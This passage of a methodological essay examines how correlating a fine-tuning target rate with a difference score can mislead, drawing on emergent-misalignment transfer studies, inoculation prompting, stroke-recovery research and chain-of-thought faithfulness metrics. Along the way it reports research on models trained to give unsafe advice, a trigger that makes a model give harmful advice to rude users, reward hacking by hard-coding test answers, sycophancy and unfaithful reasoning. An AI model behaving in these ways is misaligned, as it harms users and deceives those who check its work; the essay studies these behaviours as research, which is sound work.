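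The learning rate ranged from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻². Adapter rank ranged from 1 to 256, and some runs trained all the weights instead. The amount of data (2,048 to 6,144 examples), the number of epochs (one to three), the batch size (8 to 64) and the weight decay (0 to 0.1) varied only for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen. All the full-parameter runs used the same random seed, so the results do not show how much of the scatter is due to chance in training.

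Mukherjee and colleagues used another Qwen model to judge the answers, with separate instructions for each subject. To keep rates of 0% and 100% in the analysis, they replaced k unsafe answers out of n with (k + 0.5)/(n + 1) before taking probits. This is reasonable, but it makes the floor depend on the number of prompts. A model that gives no unsafe answers scores −2.89 probits on the 256 medical prompts and −2.52 on the 85 prompts about social problems.

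Most of the runs fell close to a line. When all the layers were trainable, whether through adapters or directly, leakage onto DIY questions after medical training followed one line across all five models with R² = 0.97, and all 14 of the pooled fits in the study's main comparison had R² of at least 0.9. Neither rate contains the other, so mathematical coupling cannot explain these fits. The high R² values are partly due to the wide range of learning rates, which ran from far too low to very high. This spread the runs from almost no unsafe advice to almost entirely unsafe advice, and a given amount of scatter lowers R² less when the points are widely spread.

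### Predicting a model left out of the fit

As a harder test, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted each line to four of the models and used it to predict leakage in the fifth from that model's target rates. Repeating this for every model and pair of subjects gave 90 tests. The median R² was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy. R² was negative in 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, meaning the line predicted leakage less accurately than the left-out model's own average would have.

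After conversion back to rates, the predictions had nearly the same typical error for both behaviours: 10.1 percentage points for unsafe advice and 9.9 for sycophancy. Much of the gap between 0.67 and 0.94 therefore probably reflects how widely leakage varied rather than how well the lines predicted it. The worst R², −6.81, was for OLMo trained on extreme sports and tested on cooking. It was that low because OLMo's leakage there hardly varied; the typical error was only 14.3 points. OLMo was also the main exception in the separate fits for each model. Its slope for leakage from sports to medicine was 0.16, while the other models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

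An error of 10 points is good enough for a rough forecast of how far a behaviour will spread, but too large for judging whether a new technique leaks 5 points less than usual. To judge that, a researcher should fit a line to ordinary runs of the same base model.

### Knobs that move a run along the line

For the larger Qwen model trained on medical advice, the slopes under different adapter ranks stayed within 0.13 of the slope under full training, and the slopes under different weight decays differed by at most 0.13. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that neither setting gives much control over transfer. This result is fairly strong for adapter rank, which they varied from 1 to full training.

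It is less surprising for weight decay. At every step, the optimiser shrinks each weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. Training on 2,048 examples in batches of 16 takes only 128 steps, so at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ the strongest setting would shrink the weights by little more than a tenth of a percent over the run. A penalty this weak would hardly alter the target rate either.

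The study gives slopes of 0.63 and 0.37 for leakage from medicine to DIY when only the first three layers or only the last three layers are trained. With an invented intercept of −1 for both, the lines look like this on the raw scale:

| Target rate | Leakage, slope 0.63 | Selectivity, slope 0.63 | Leakage, slope 0.37 | Selectivity, slope 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
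| 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.55 |

A setting that only strengthens learning moves a run down a column. On the steeper line, selectivity rises to a peak of 0.49 at a target rate of 85% and then declines, although every point lies on the same line. Target rate and selectivity would therefore be positively correlated in a sweep that stopped at 85% and negatively correlated in one that started there, but neither correlation would reflect a better way to train.

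A setting that changes the line moves a run across the table. At a target rate of 90%, reducing the slope from 0.63 to 0.37 cuts leakage from 42% to 30% with no loss of the target behaviour. At a target rate of 10%, however, leakage is slightly higher with the shallower line.

In the same illustration, if the slope rose from 0.63 to 0.76 and the intercept stayed at −1, leakage at a target rate of 90% would rise from 42% to 49%. A developer might well care about 7 percentage points, so a slope that is stable to within 0.13 does not rule out useful differences between settings.

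### Subtracting probits

Subtracting probits instead of rates leaves the difference score coupled to the target rate, because the score still contains that rate. Along a transfer line, the coupling disappears only when the slope is 1. On the line with slope 0.63, for example, Φ⁻¹(T) − Φ⁻¹(L) grows from 0.53 at a target rate of 10% to 1.86 at 99%, and its correlation with the probit of the target rate is exactly 1.

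Memory researchers have long used both kinds of difference. In a recognition test, people study a list of words and later judge whether each word is old or new. Researchers often subtract the share of new words called old from the share of old words called old. Someone who becomes more willing to answer "old", without remembering any better, raises both shares, much as longer training can raise both target rate and leakage.

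Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026), in *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, simulated thousands of experiments in which two conditions differed only in this readiness. Both the raw difference and d′, the difference between the two probits, too often indicated a difference in memory when there was none. They recommend a related measure, d_a, which allows the two kinds of word to vary by different amounts. On the illustrative line with slope 0.63, d_a is 1.20 at every target rate. But calculating d_a requires the slope, which cannot be estimated from a single run, and a researcher who has the slope can measure how far a run lies above or below the line without using d_a.

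The choice between the two differences does not always matter. In *BRAND*, a database of how well people remember brands and logos, the raw difference and d′ correlated at 0.97 or more. They are unlikely to agree so closely in a sweep that runs from almost no learning to almost complete learning, because the two scales disagree most near the ends.

### Changing which layers learn

For unsafe advice, training only the last three layers did change the line. The slope was lower than when only the first three layers were trained, in all ten pairs of subjects and in 48 of 50 comparisons within single models. In the larger Qwen, it was also lower than when the whole model was trained, for every pair. The median difference there was 0.28, compared with 0.13 for adapter rank and weight decay. The points scattered more when only a few layers were trained, and 17 of the 28 pooled fits reached R² =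 0.9.

Mukherjee and colleagues do not know why depth matters. They also tried activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it writes, without changing the weights. Steering produced the most unsafe advice at the middle layers, and the slopes there showed no consistent trend with depth, so the layers where unsafe behaviour is easiest to trigger do not explain the result.

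Sycophancy behaved differently. Whichever layers they trained, leakage roughly equalled the target rate, so selectivity was close to zero at every level of learning.

A lower slope does not guarantee less leakage, since the intercept could be higher. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore also paired runs that trained the first layers with runs that trained the last layers. The runs in each pair had the same settings, apart from the learning rate, and their target rates differed by no more than 2 points. The median difference across the 302 pairs was 0.39 points, or one answer in 256. Across 1,450 comparisons on other subjects, training the last layers gave less leakage 63% of the time, and the median reduction was only 2 points. Where both runs had target rates of at least 50%, it gave less leakage 94% of the time, with a median reduction of 28 points.

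The overall reduction is small mainly because many of the runs had learned little and so had little to leak. Three quarters of the pairs came from the larger Qwen, and each pair counted once for every subject tested, so 1,450 greatly overstates the independent evidence. Tightening the tolerance to 1 point or relaxing it to 5 barely changed the overall result.

### A stricter judge

Raw rates in the study also depended heavily on the judge. Mukherjee and colleagues had GPT-4o score the same answers under stricter instructions from earlier research on misalignment. The original judge rated 25.4% of the 547,156 answers about medicine and DIY as unsafe, compared with 4.3% under the stricter procedure. The highest target rate fell from 98% to 25%, and the highest leakage onto DIY questions was 17.5%.

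A selectivity score from the stricter procedure could therefore never exceed 0.25, even for a model that leaked nothing, while a score from the original judge could approach 1. The slopes changed much less. When the whole model was trained, they lay between 0.56 and 0.70 for all the judging procedures, and the last layers always had a lower slope than the first. In the threshold picture, a stricter judge raises the threshold in both contexts, which moves every run down the line but need not change the line's slope.

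### When the line breaks down

Later work on image classifiers gives reasons not to expect a positive correlation in every setting. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 classifiers on satellite photographs in which the region gave a misleading clue to the correct label. With clean labels, accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data rose together. When they corrupted many of the labels and trained the models until they had memorised all of them, the correlation turned negative. It was positive again when early stopping, stronger regularisation or smaller model size kept the models from memorising every label.

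Training length moved models along a line in Miller and colleagues' experiments, but it can also change the relation itself. Fine-tuning datasets are often small enough for a model to memorise, and some contain wrong or inconsistent examples. Mukherjee and colleagues' sweep may not have tested this possibility, because it used only one to three epochs on a few thousand examples.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, arguing that accuracy on the line is an artifact of benchmarks where misleading shortcuts never lower accuracy. For example, a classifier might learn to recognise cows by the grass around them, and it will still score well if the test images show cows on grass. The line disappears in tests where the shortcut does harm, but most of the popular datasets they examined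 do not include such tests.

Averaging can hide the same failure. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard benchmarks for groups of images on which more accurate models did worse. They found coherent groups of this kind, some containing more than half of the test set, even though more accurate models did better on average over the whole set. A leakage rate averaged over many questions could likewise hide that stronger training reduces leakage on some questions and raises it sharply on others.

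In fine-tuning, the relationship between leakage and the target rate probably depends largely on what the training data show about context. Mukherjee and colleagues' examples showed unsafe answers on one subject and no sign that other subjects should be different, so it is unsurprising that leakage rose with the target rate. If a dataset paired unsafe medical answers with safe answers about DIY, leakage might fall as the target rate rose, because a model that learned the data better would also learn where the behaviour does not belong.

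## The dispute over proportional recovery after stroke

Stroke researchers have argued at length about a correlation built the same way as r(T, S). During the 2010s, many of them came to accept that recovery from a stroke follows a simple rule. Their main evidence was correlations, often around 0.9 or higher, between a score and a difference calculated from that score. Critics reanalysed the published studies, defenders went back to the original patients with better tests, and two of the critics then reviewed the defenders' paper.

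### The rule and its evidence

Doctors often use the Fugl-Meyer scale, which runs from 0 to 66, to measure how well a patient can move an arm. A patient's initial impairment is 66 minus the score soon after the stroke, and recovery is the gain over the next three or six months. Under the proportional recovery rule, which Prabhakaran and colleagues first described in 2008, most patients regain about 70% of their initial impairment. Someone who starts at 26 has lost 40 points and should regain about 28, finishing at about 54. A minority recover far less. Researchers call these patients non-fitters and leave them out when correlating initial impairment with recovery.

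The evidence looked very strong. In *Recovery after stroke* (2018), Hope, Friston and colleagues counted five studies since 2015, with more than 500 patients in several countries, in which most patients regained about 70% of what they had lost, whatever their age, sex or amount of therapy. Other studies extended the rule to leg movement, attention and language, and even to rats. Winters and colleagues reported that initial scores explained 94% of the variance in the recovery of 146 patients, after excluding 65 who did not fit the rule. Hope and colleagues call effects of this size unprecedented in the prediction of human behaviour. They add that if the initial damage largely determines how patients who fit the rule end up, therapy must be doing very little for them.

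Both variables in these correlations contain the initial score. If remaining impairment means 66 minus the final score, then

recovery = initial impairment − remaining impairment

This has the form S = T − L, with initial impairment in the place of the target rate and remaining impairment in the place of leakage. If every patient followed the 70% rule exactly, the standard deviation of remaining impairment would be 0.3 times that of initial impairment. With that ratio, the correlation between initial impairment and recovery cannot fall below 0.95, even if someone shuffles the final scores among the patients. (Many of the papers correlate recovery with the initial score instead of the initial impairment, which only reverses the sign.)

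### Recovering the raw scores

Two critiques appeared online on the same day in December 2018. In one, Hope and colleagues asked whether the correlations meant that doctors could predict patients' outcomes. Adding a patient's predicted recovery to the initial score gives a predicted final score, but these predictions correlate with the actual final scores no better than the initial scores do. They therefore call a correlation with recovery spurious when it is clearly stronger than the correlation between initial and final scores.

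They found only one study, by Zarahn and colleagues, that had published each patient's scores. Across all 30 patients, initial impairment correlated at 0.49 with recovery (24% of the variance explained), and initial scores correlated at 0.80 with final scores (64%). Without the seven non-fitters, the correlation with recovery rose to 0.95 (90%) and the correlation with final scores fell to 0.75 (56%).

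For studies without individual scores, Hope and colleagues used the coupling formula to calculate the correlation between initial and final scores from the reported correlation and the two standard deviations. In a study of language recovery, the reported correlation of about 0.9 was compatible with a correlation between initial and final scores of either 0.78 or zero. Readers therefore could not tell from the reported correlation whether the initial score predicted the final score well or not at all.

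*Is the proportional recovery rule applicable to the lower limb* (2018) describes recovery of arm movement, attention and speech as "highly predictable". But in its data on leg movement, and in those of Winters and colleagues, final scores varied so little that the formula guaranteed a correlation about as high as the reported one, whatever the relation between initial and final scores. Hope and colleagues had to estimate both spreads from interquartile ranges, so these calculations are rough. In another study, the figures for a combined group of 76 patients implied a correlation of only 0.05 between initial scores and recovery, so those patients seem to have gained about the same number of points whatever their initial scores.

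### Constant gains and random recovery

A constant gain can also appear to follow the proportional recovery rule if the scale has a maximum. Hope and colleagues simulated patients with initial scores between 0 and 65, added 33 points to each score, and capped the final scores at 66. The rule is false for these patients, since someone who starts at 0 regains half of what was lost and someone who starts at 40 regains all of it. But initial impairment correlated with recovery at 0.90, and at 0.88 after they shuffled the final scores. Initial and final scores correlated at 0.89 before the shuffle, so checking the raw scores would not have exposed the mistake. Because scores cannot exceed 66, remaining impairment cannot fall below zero, and this limit compresses the differences between patients much as a floor compresses the differences in leakage between lightly trained models.

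The other critique, *Taking Proportional Out of Stroke Recovery* (Hawe, Scott and Dukelow, 2019), simulated patients who recovered by random amounts. More than 80% of the simulations produced slopes and R² values close to the published ones, according to a summary on a stroke survivor's blog (oc1dean, *Recovery Post-Stroke*, 2019). The paper also pooled data from 373 real patients in six studies. Their recovery varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33.4%, despite an R² of 0.86, and the number who regained about 70% was close to what chance would produce.

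Lohse, Hawe and colleagues (2020) explained how random recovery could look so orderly in *Statistical considerations for drawing conclusions about recovery*. In their simulation, each patient's final score was equally likely to fall anywhere in the range open to that patient. On average, patients regained about half of what they had lost, which gave a slope of 0.50. In the pooled real data, the slope was 0.42 with all patients included and 0.77 without the non-fitters.

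Lohse and colleagues then ran their simulated patients through the kind of clustering method that some studies had used to identify non-fitters. The average slope among the simulated "fitters" was 0.78, and 54% of simulated samples of 373 patients had a slope at least as high as the real one. None of the simulated patients followed a rule, yet the method still classified some of them as non-fitters. This is probably because a patient can fall far short of the predicted recovery but cannot exceed it by much, since the maximum score is 66, so discarding the outliers mostly removes poor recoveries.

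The choice of null value matters as much here as it does for r(T, S). One simulated sample of 30 patients had a slope of 0.62, which differed significantly from zero (p < 0.001) but not from the 0.50 that random recovery produces (p = 0.34).

These simulations undermine the slope as evidence for the rule, but they don't show that random recovery describes real patients well. Goldsmith and colleagues object that Lohse and colleagues compared only the slopes and didn't check whether real patients fall into two groups more clearly than patients simulated with random recovery. The patients in the data of Winters and colleagues do, and a test of how tightly they clustered rejected random recovery (p < 0.001).

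### The case for a real pattern

Goldsmith and colleagues, several of whom have published evidence for the rule, accept the coupling formula. They rewrite it in terms of the correlation between initial and final scores, r(x, y), and the variance ratio k, which is the variance of the final scores divided by that of the initial scores.

Two of their simulated datasets have the same variance ratio, 0.16. Initial and final scores are uncorrelated in the first and correlate at 0.9 in the second. By the formula, initial impairment correlates with recovery at 0.93 in the first and 0.96 in the second. These correlations are almost the same, but a doctor could use the initial score to predict the final one only in the second dataset.

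Hope and colleagues' definition would make the first correlation spurious, but Goldsmith and colleagues make a good argument that it reflects a real pattern. In that dataset, the initial scores average 30 points with a standard deviation of 14, and the final scores average 53 with a standard deviation of 5.6. The patients' scores ended much closer together than they began, so those who had lost more must have gained more. A scientist who wants to understand recovery should try to find out why, even if the initial score is useless for predicting the final one.

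However, this argument supports a weaker claim than the proportional recovery rule. Howard Bowman, a co-author of Hope and colleagues' critique, noted in the published reviews of Goldsmith and colleagues' paper that the variance ratio could be small even if the average patient had not improved at all. Goldsmith and colleagues also accept that a ceiling can produce a small ratio.

They then calculated both quantities for the patients classed as recoverers in three real datasets. In the table, the share of recovery explained follows from the coupling formula, and the other figures are their own:

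| Dataset | Variance ratio (k) | r(x, y) | Variance in recovery explained | Variance in final scores explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winters | 0.07 | 0.59 | 94% | 35% |
| Zarahn | 0.13 | 0.75 | 90% | 56% |
| Stinear and Byblow | 0.39 | 0.73 | 62% | 55% |

In all three datasets, the ratios were clearly below 1 and the correlations clearly above 0, so the scores were related, unlike those in the textbook example. Even so, the first row supports much of the criticism. The rule does explain the famous 94% of the variance in recovery, but it explains only 35% of the variance in patients' final outcomes.

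Chong and colleagues also reject the objections about ceilings and random recovery. Patients generally improve after a stroke but don't recover more than they lost, so their final scores must lie between the initial score and full function. This makes final scores less variable than initial scores. Chong and colleagues see this compression towards the ceiling as part of how recovery works, not as a fault in the analysis. Hawe and colleagues' randomly recovering patients were subject to the same limits, so their recovery did depend on their impairment. When Chong and colleagues generated initial scores and recoveries at random without a ceiling, the relation between them disappeared. They consider a constant gain unrealistic for mildly impaired patients, who would finish better than they were before the stroke.

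They expect measurement error to inflate the correlation only slightly. In one simulation, initial scores ranged from 0 to 100 and true recovery was unrelated to them. Measurement errors spanning 50 points, far larger than those of a real test, created a correlation of only about 0.2.

This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the rule much less interesting. If almost any recovery within natural limits produces the correlation, finding it again in another group of patients adds little. Chong and colleagues call the rule valid but not "particularly groundbreaking", and they see no need for researchers to keep demonstrating it in new populations or on new scales. A patient can also reach the top of the scale, 66, and still have problems that the test misses.

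### Predicting new patients

Correlations could not distinguish the rule from a constant gain with a ceiling, so Goldsmith and colleagues compared how well different models predicted final scores. They fitted each model to a random 80% of the patients, predicted the final scores of the rest, and recorded the median error in points, repeating this 1,000 times for each dataset. The rule predicts recovery, but adding the initial score gives a predicted final score. All the models were then predicting the same quantity, so coupling could not make any of them look better.

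Goldsmith and colleagues compared the rule with four other models: the average final score for everyone, a constant gain with a ceiling, an exponential curve and a flexible smooth curve. They first tried the method on simulated patients. When these patients had all made a large, nearly constant gain up to the ceiling, the constant-gain model predicted best and the rule predicted fairly badly, so the method could detect the alternative that worried the critics. On the three real datasets, the constant-gain model predicted poorly. The rule predicted about as well as the two curves, and perhaps slightly better on two of the three.

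In the first round of review, Bowman argued that a constant gain with a ceiling could explain their results. After they added that model to the comparison, he wrote that they had "convincingly countered" his argument. He still thought the evidence for the rule over the two curves was weak, because the models' prediction errors overlapped heavily and the rule's main advantage was its simplicity. Another reviewer, evidently Hope, complained that the paper had defeated a "straw man". The critics had never claimed that the rule was irrelevant, and some had already published evidence for a weaker version of it.

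That earlier work, by Bonkhoff and colleagues, left out mildly impaired patients to reduce the effect of the ceiling. The rule was again among the best models, but it explained only 21% of the variance in final scores. Goldsmith and colleagues think even this is enough to suggest an important biological mechanism, while Bonkhoff and colleagues doubt that it is enough to make predictions about individual patients. Both could be right. The rule is still a fair description of the average patient among those who recover, but it has much less predictive power than the original studies suggested.

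The separate group of poor recoverers is probably real too, because some researchers can now identify it without looking at anyone's recovery. Stinear and Byblow classified their patients by whether magnetic stimulation of the brain produced a response in the affected arm. *Predictive value of motor-evoked potentials for upper limb functional outcomes* (2025) found that patients with a response regained 78.6% of their lost function on average, compared with 43.7% for those without one. The standard deviations were 28 and 37 percentage points, so an individual patient could be far from the average.

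### Where the comparison with fine-tuning fails

Stroke researchers could not assign patients their initial impairment, so they had to work with the scores they observed. Much of the dispute was about which process could have produced those scores. A fine-tuning researcher can retrain the same base model with a different training setting and compare leakage at the same target rate. Such experiments can answer questions that stroke researchers could only approach by comparing statistical models.

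The timing of the measurements also differs. A stroke patient has an initial score and, months later, a final score, so it makes sense to ask what made patients' scores more similar in between. Target rate and leakage both describe the same finished model. If leakage varies less than target rate across a sweep, that is not convergence, because no run started at its target rate and moved to its leakage rate.

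## How often published fine-tuning studies are exposed to the problem

Hope and colleagues showed how far coupling had spread in stroke research by redoing the calculations in published studies. Nobody seems to have done this for fine-tuning. There is no published count of papers that correlate a target rate with a selectivity score, and no clear example is known of a paper that presents such a correlation as a finding about training. The lack of examples is only mildly reassuring, because such a correlation could easily be in an appendix or an internal report, and few abstracts would mention it.

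A handful of papers is too few to estimate what percentage of studies are exposed, but enough to show where the problem can arise. Several report target behaviour and leakage as two separate numbers. Others subtract one from the other or rescale them, which becomes a problem if someone correlates the result with either original number. A few report correlations that look artifactual but have different weaknesses.

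### Two rates, reported separately

If a paper reports two separate rates, neither is calculated from the other. Mukherjee and colleagues' transfer lines use separate rates, as does most work on inoculation prompting. *Story Imprinting* (2026), which also reports them separately, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories, in some of which a helpful character starts giving subtly harmful advice after an insult. With only 100 such stories in the data, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. Each of four fine-tuned models was tested in 720 conversations of each kind. The zero rate with polite users directly supports the claim that the model learned the trigger. Subtracting it from the rate with rude users would have given the same 16%.

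The target rate still needs a baseline. When the researchers repeated the experiment with another model, Kimi-K2.6, it gave some harmful advice to rude users even without the sabotage stories. Apparently it treated the insult as a rejection of its safe advice and gave the opposite advice.

However, two reported rates sometimes carry the same information. Tan and colleagues also trained a model on maths answers, half in Spanish and half in French. Without inoculation, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When they inoculated the Spanish half, it answered reliably in French. Because almost every answer is in one language or the other, the French rate (T) and the Spanish rate (L) add up to about 1, so T − L is about 2T − 1. Target rate and selectivity would therefore correlate at about 1 whatever the training did.

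A milder version of this appears in Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), who independently had the same idea and also called their paper *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained models on coding solutions that cheat by hard-coding the answer to the one test shown in the prompt. They count a new solution as correct if it passes that test and two hidden ones, and as a hack if it passes only the visible test. Inoculated models hacked less and solved more. With two of the four inoculation prompts, a Qwen model did better than before training, although every training example was a hack.

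No solution can be both correct and a hack, so if the share of solutions that fail the visible test stays the same, any drop in hacks means an equal rise in correct solutions. "Fewer hacks" and "more correct solutions" are then the same finding, and T − L would count it twice.

In another experiment by Wichers and colleagues, on replies to Reddit posts, the desired trait was persuasiveness and the undesired one was harassment. Persuasiveness rose slightly when harassment fell. They suspect that their judge finds less toxic replies more persuasive, in which case harassment was lowering the persuasiveness score.

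Africa and Holmes also compare their invented-word method with GRAFT, which steers the updates from flagged harmful examples into a separate set of parameters and then deletes those parameters. GRAFT leaked less in 11 of 12 comparisons on the main tasks. But on extreme-sports advice with the model Gemma, only 13% of GRAFT's answers kept the historical background that the data should have taught, against 89% for the invented word. GRAFT also leaked less on every model in their reward-hacking test, but that test has no desired trait. Without a target rate, one can't tell whether GRAFT contained the hacking or the model just learned less of everything.

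### Differences and rescaled scores

Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task. Coupling cannot explain their main comparison, because the two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task. It could, however, produce a correlation between selectivity and real-task accuracy across probes whose accuracy varied widely.

In Sumit and colleagues' study, coupling accounts for the fall in selectivity among the students that hardly learned the backdoor. They warn about this and report the rates separately, which should keep a careful reader from being misled.

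A ratio in *Correlation or Causation* (2025), a study of reasoning and not of fine-tuning, is riskier. The researchers added one or two irrelevant numbers to each problem in a maths test and defined a model's reliance on spurious features as

(accuracy − accuracy with the extra numbers) / accuracy

A model whose accuracy falls from 50% to 45% scores 10%, while one that falls from 90% to 85% scores 5.6%, although both lost five points. The study then treats high accuracy and low reliance together as signs of "strong causality", so accuracy counts in a model's favour twice.

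Dymkiewicz and colleagues rescale the trait scores against reference models when they compare stratified and ordinary inoculation. The reference scores are constant within each experiment, so they cannot make the two traits correlate. But the researchers also set rescaled scores below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1.

The cut-off at 1 distorts some comparisons. In the experiment on financial advice, the desired trait was technical terminology. Ordinary inoculation scored 87.9, above the reference model's 83.1, so it counts as 1. The stratified method scored 80.1, which becomes 0.91. The 7.8-point gap between the two methods would be 0.23 on the rescaled axis without the cut-off, but appears as 0.09. On medical advice, the stratified method exceeds the reference, so the cut-off lowers its score instead. Averaged over all six experiments, the stratified method's advantage in retention is 0.09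 with the cut-off and 0.10 without, so the cut-off does not explain the result.

Coupling does not explain the stratified method's apparent selectivity either. Compared with ordinary inoculation on the same 5% of clean examples, the method lowered the undesired trait in all six experiments and scored higher on the desired trait in five, so in those five it looks more selective on any scale. In the exception, financial advice, the undesired trait fell from 76.7 to 17.4, so a higher difference score would have arisen despite the target rate.

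Their unscaled results can also be used to see what subtraction would do. These are the eight models from the extreme sports experiment, scored from 0 to 100 under a standard helpful-assistant prompt. "Mixed" examples contain both historical background and dangerous advice, and "clean" ones contain only the background.

| Training | Historical background (T) | Dangerous advice (L) | T − L |
|---|---|---|---|
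| None | 2.0 | 16.1 | −14.1 |
| Mixed only | 83.5 | 86.1 | −2.6 |
| Mixed only, inoculated | 79.4 | 69.6 | 9.8 |
| 5% clean | 84.1 | 81.8 | 2.3 |
| 5% clean, inoculated | 76.7 | 58.3 | 18.4 |
| 5% clean, stratified | 83.0 | 22.5 | 60.5 |
| All clean | 81.9 | 26.7 | 55.2 |
| Small clean set alone | 40.0 | 35.7 | 4.3 |

By the difference score, the model trained only on mixed examples is better than the model before fine-tuning, although its danger score is 70 points higher. The inoculated model in the fifth row also does better than the model trained only on the small clean set, although its danger score is 23 points higher. In both cases, a higher score for historical background more than offsets the higher danger score.

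Across these eight models, T correlates with T − L at 0.53. In the experiment on financial advice, the same calculation gives −0.19. One might conclude that learning the desired trait helps with selectivity in one experiment and perhaps harms it slightly in the other. But in both, models with more of the desired trait tend to show more of the undesired one, with correlations of 0.56 and 0.67. The sign changes only because the undesired score rises by 0.52 points for each point of the desired one in the first experiment and by 1.28 in the second. If the danger scores for extreme sports were shuffled among the models, the correlation would average roughly 0.7, higher than the 0.53 in the real data. (Eight models trained in different ways are not a sweep, and neither 0.53 nor −0.19 is distinguishable from zero.)

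### Correlations that look exposed

Africa and Holmes title one of their analyses "Leakage tracks drift". Drift is how far fine-tuning has moved the model's internal state, at the start of an answer, in the direction associated with recklessness in the base model. They ranked six training methods by drift and by leakage, for three models and two subjects, and found rank correlations between 0.49 and 0.94.

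Coupling cannot produce these correlations, because drift is measured from activations and leakage from judged text. But with only six methods, random rankings give a correlation of 0.49 or more about 18% of the time. One method could also account for much of the correlation. If the model without inoculation ranks highest on both measures, as one would expect, and the other five are in random order, the correlation averages 0.43. The correlation is positive in all six panels, which adds some support, but the panels compare much the same methods and are not six independent tests. It is still quite plausible that a model whose state has shifted towards recklessness gives more reckless answers, but the correlation isn't strong evidence for it.

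Measuring drift as a change from the base model does not distort the correlations within any one of Africa and Holmes's panels. All the methods in a panel start from the same base model, and subtracting the same number from every point leaves a correlation unchanged. A shared baseline would matter only if they had pooled the three models, because the starting values would then differ from point to point. Two changes measured from the same varying starting value can correlate even when the measurements themselves are unrelated. For example, if the starting value and the two final values are independent and equally variable, the changes correlate at 0.5.

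This also removes most of the doubt about a better-known proposal by Wichers and colleagues, that the more strongly a prompt elicits an unwanted behaviour before fine-tuning, the better it inoculates against that behaviour. They measured both for all the prompts they had tried and found correlations of 0.57 for reward hacking and for sycophancy, 0.69 for harassment and 0.90 for a misleading clue in restaurant reviews. Even if they calculated both quantities as changes from one baseline, every prompt within an experiment would share that baseline, so it could not have created the correlation.

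The correlations also include neutral and unrelated instructions, which elicit little and inoculate poorly. Part of each correlation may therefore reflect the difference between relevant and irrelevant prompts, which is less useful to someone choosing among relevant ones. Three instructions elicited a lot of sycophancy but inoculated badly, and an example of a hacked solution elicited no hacking from Mixtral but inoculated well. In a Qwen base model, no prompt elicited any hacking, so elicitation could not be used to choose between prompts.

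The correlation also covers only the unwanted behaviour, so a prompt that stopped all learning would count as very effective. Riché and colleagues checked how their own prompts affected both the desired and the undesired trait before fine-tuning.

### A measure of faithfulness that tracked accuracy

Researchers have already done a reanalysis of this kind for work on chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Lanham and colleagues had measured unfaithfulness as the share of multiple-choice questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without its reasoning. They argued that if the reasoning doesn't change the answer, the model had probably settled on its answer before writing the reasoning. In the family of models they tested, the 13-billion-parameter model appeared more faithful than both smaller and larger ones.

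Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the test on three other model families. They found that weak models often scored as unfaithful only because they favoured one letter, such as A, whatever the question. To correct for this, they divided the score by how often a model picks the same letter after the options are shuffled. The original score had almost no linear relation to accuracy (R² = 0.025), but the corrected score followed accuracy closely (R² = 0.74), and they therefore doubted that it measured faithfulness.

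This is closely related to coupling, though not strictly an example of it, because accuracy appears in neither formula. If a model is right on 90% of questions with its reasoning and on 90% without, the two sets of answers must agree at least 80% of the time. The divisor strengthens the effect. With four options, a perfect model picks the same letter after a shuffle only a quarter of the time, because the right answer usually moves, so its corrected score is 1/0.25 = 4. A model that ignores the question and has the same letter preferences with and without reasoning repeats a letter equally often in both tests, so it scores about 1. The corrected score must therefore be higher for perfect models than for useless ones, whether or not their reasoning is faithful. Weak models' tendency to repeat a letter hid this effect in the original score.

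The problem has persisted. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) compared several detectors with human judgements of which reasoning was unfaithful. They scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a random unfaithful case above a random faithful one, so guessing would score 0.5. A detector that used only whether the answer was wrong scored 0.696, which matched or beat every purpose-built metric based on the model's behaviour. Only a language model acting as judge did better, at 0.782.

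They then separated right answers from wrong ones, which is equivalent to comparing fine-tuned models at the same target rate. The metrics scored between 0.63 and 0.67 among right answers, so they detect something besides accuracy. Among wrong answers, which included 69% of the unfaithful cases, no metric was detectably better than chance.

This result points in the opposite direction to the corrected score, on which more accurate models were less faithful. The results do not strictly conflict, because one study compares whole models and the other compares individual answers, but the contrast adds to the doubts about that score.

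### When leakage falls for another reason

Measured leakage can also fall for a non-algebraic reason, because the model has tied everything it learned to the training prompt. Riché and Warncke (2026) call this conditionalisation in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. In ordinary inoculation, the model may learn to show all the trained traits when the instruction is present and fewer when it is absent. Leakage under ordinary prompts then falls even if the wording of the instruction was irrelevant.

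Suppose training without any special prompt gives a target rate (T) of 0.80 and leakage (L) of 0.50. Training with a fixed prompt about honey instead makes both traits conditional on that prompt, and under ordinary prompts they fall to 0.32 and 0.20. A paper that measured only leakage could report a 60% reduction. T − L would fall from 0.30 to 0.12 and T/L would stay at 1.6, so neither would suggest an improvement. But if the researcher measures the target behaviour on questions close to the training data, where it stays at 0.80, and leakage on distant ones, T − L doubles to 0.60, and the model looks far more selective without having learned to distinguish the two traits.

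Some studies measure the target behaviour and leakage at different distances from the training data. In their experiment on bad medical advice, Riché and Warncke scored the advice on the training questions, but scored general misalignment on unrelated subjects. One irrelevant prompt about being a chess player reduced the misalignment but not the bad advice. In a reply to a reader, they suggest that a change of context may weaken traits far from the training data before it weakens closer ones.

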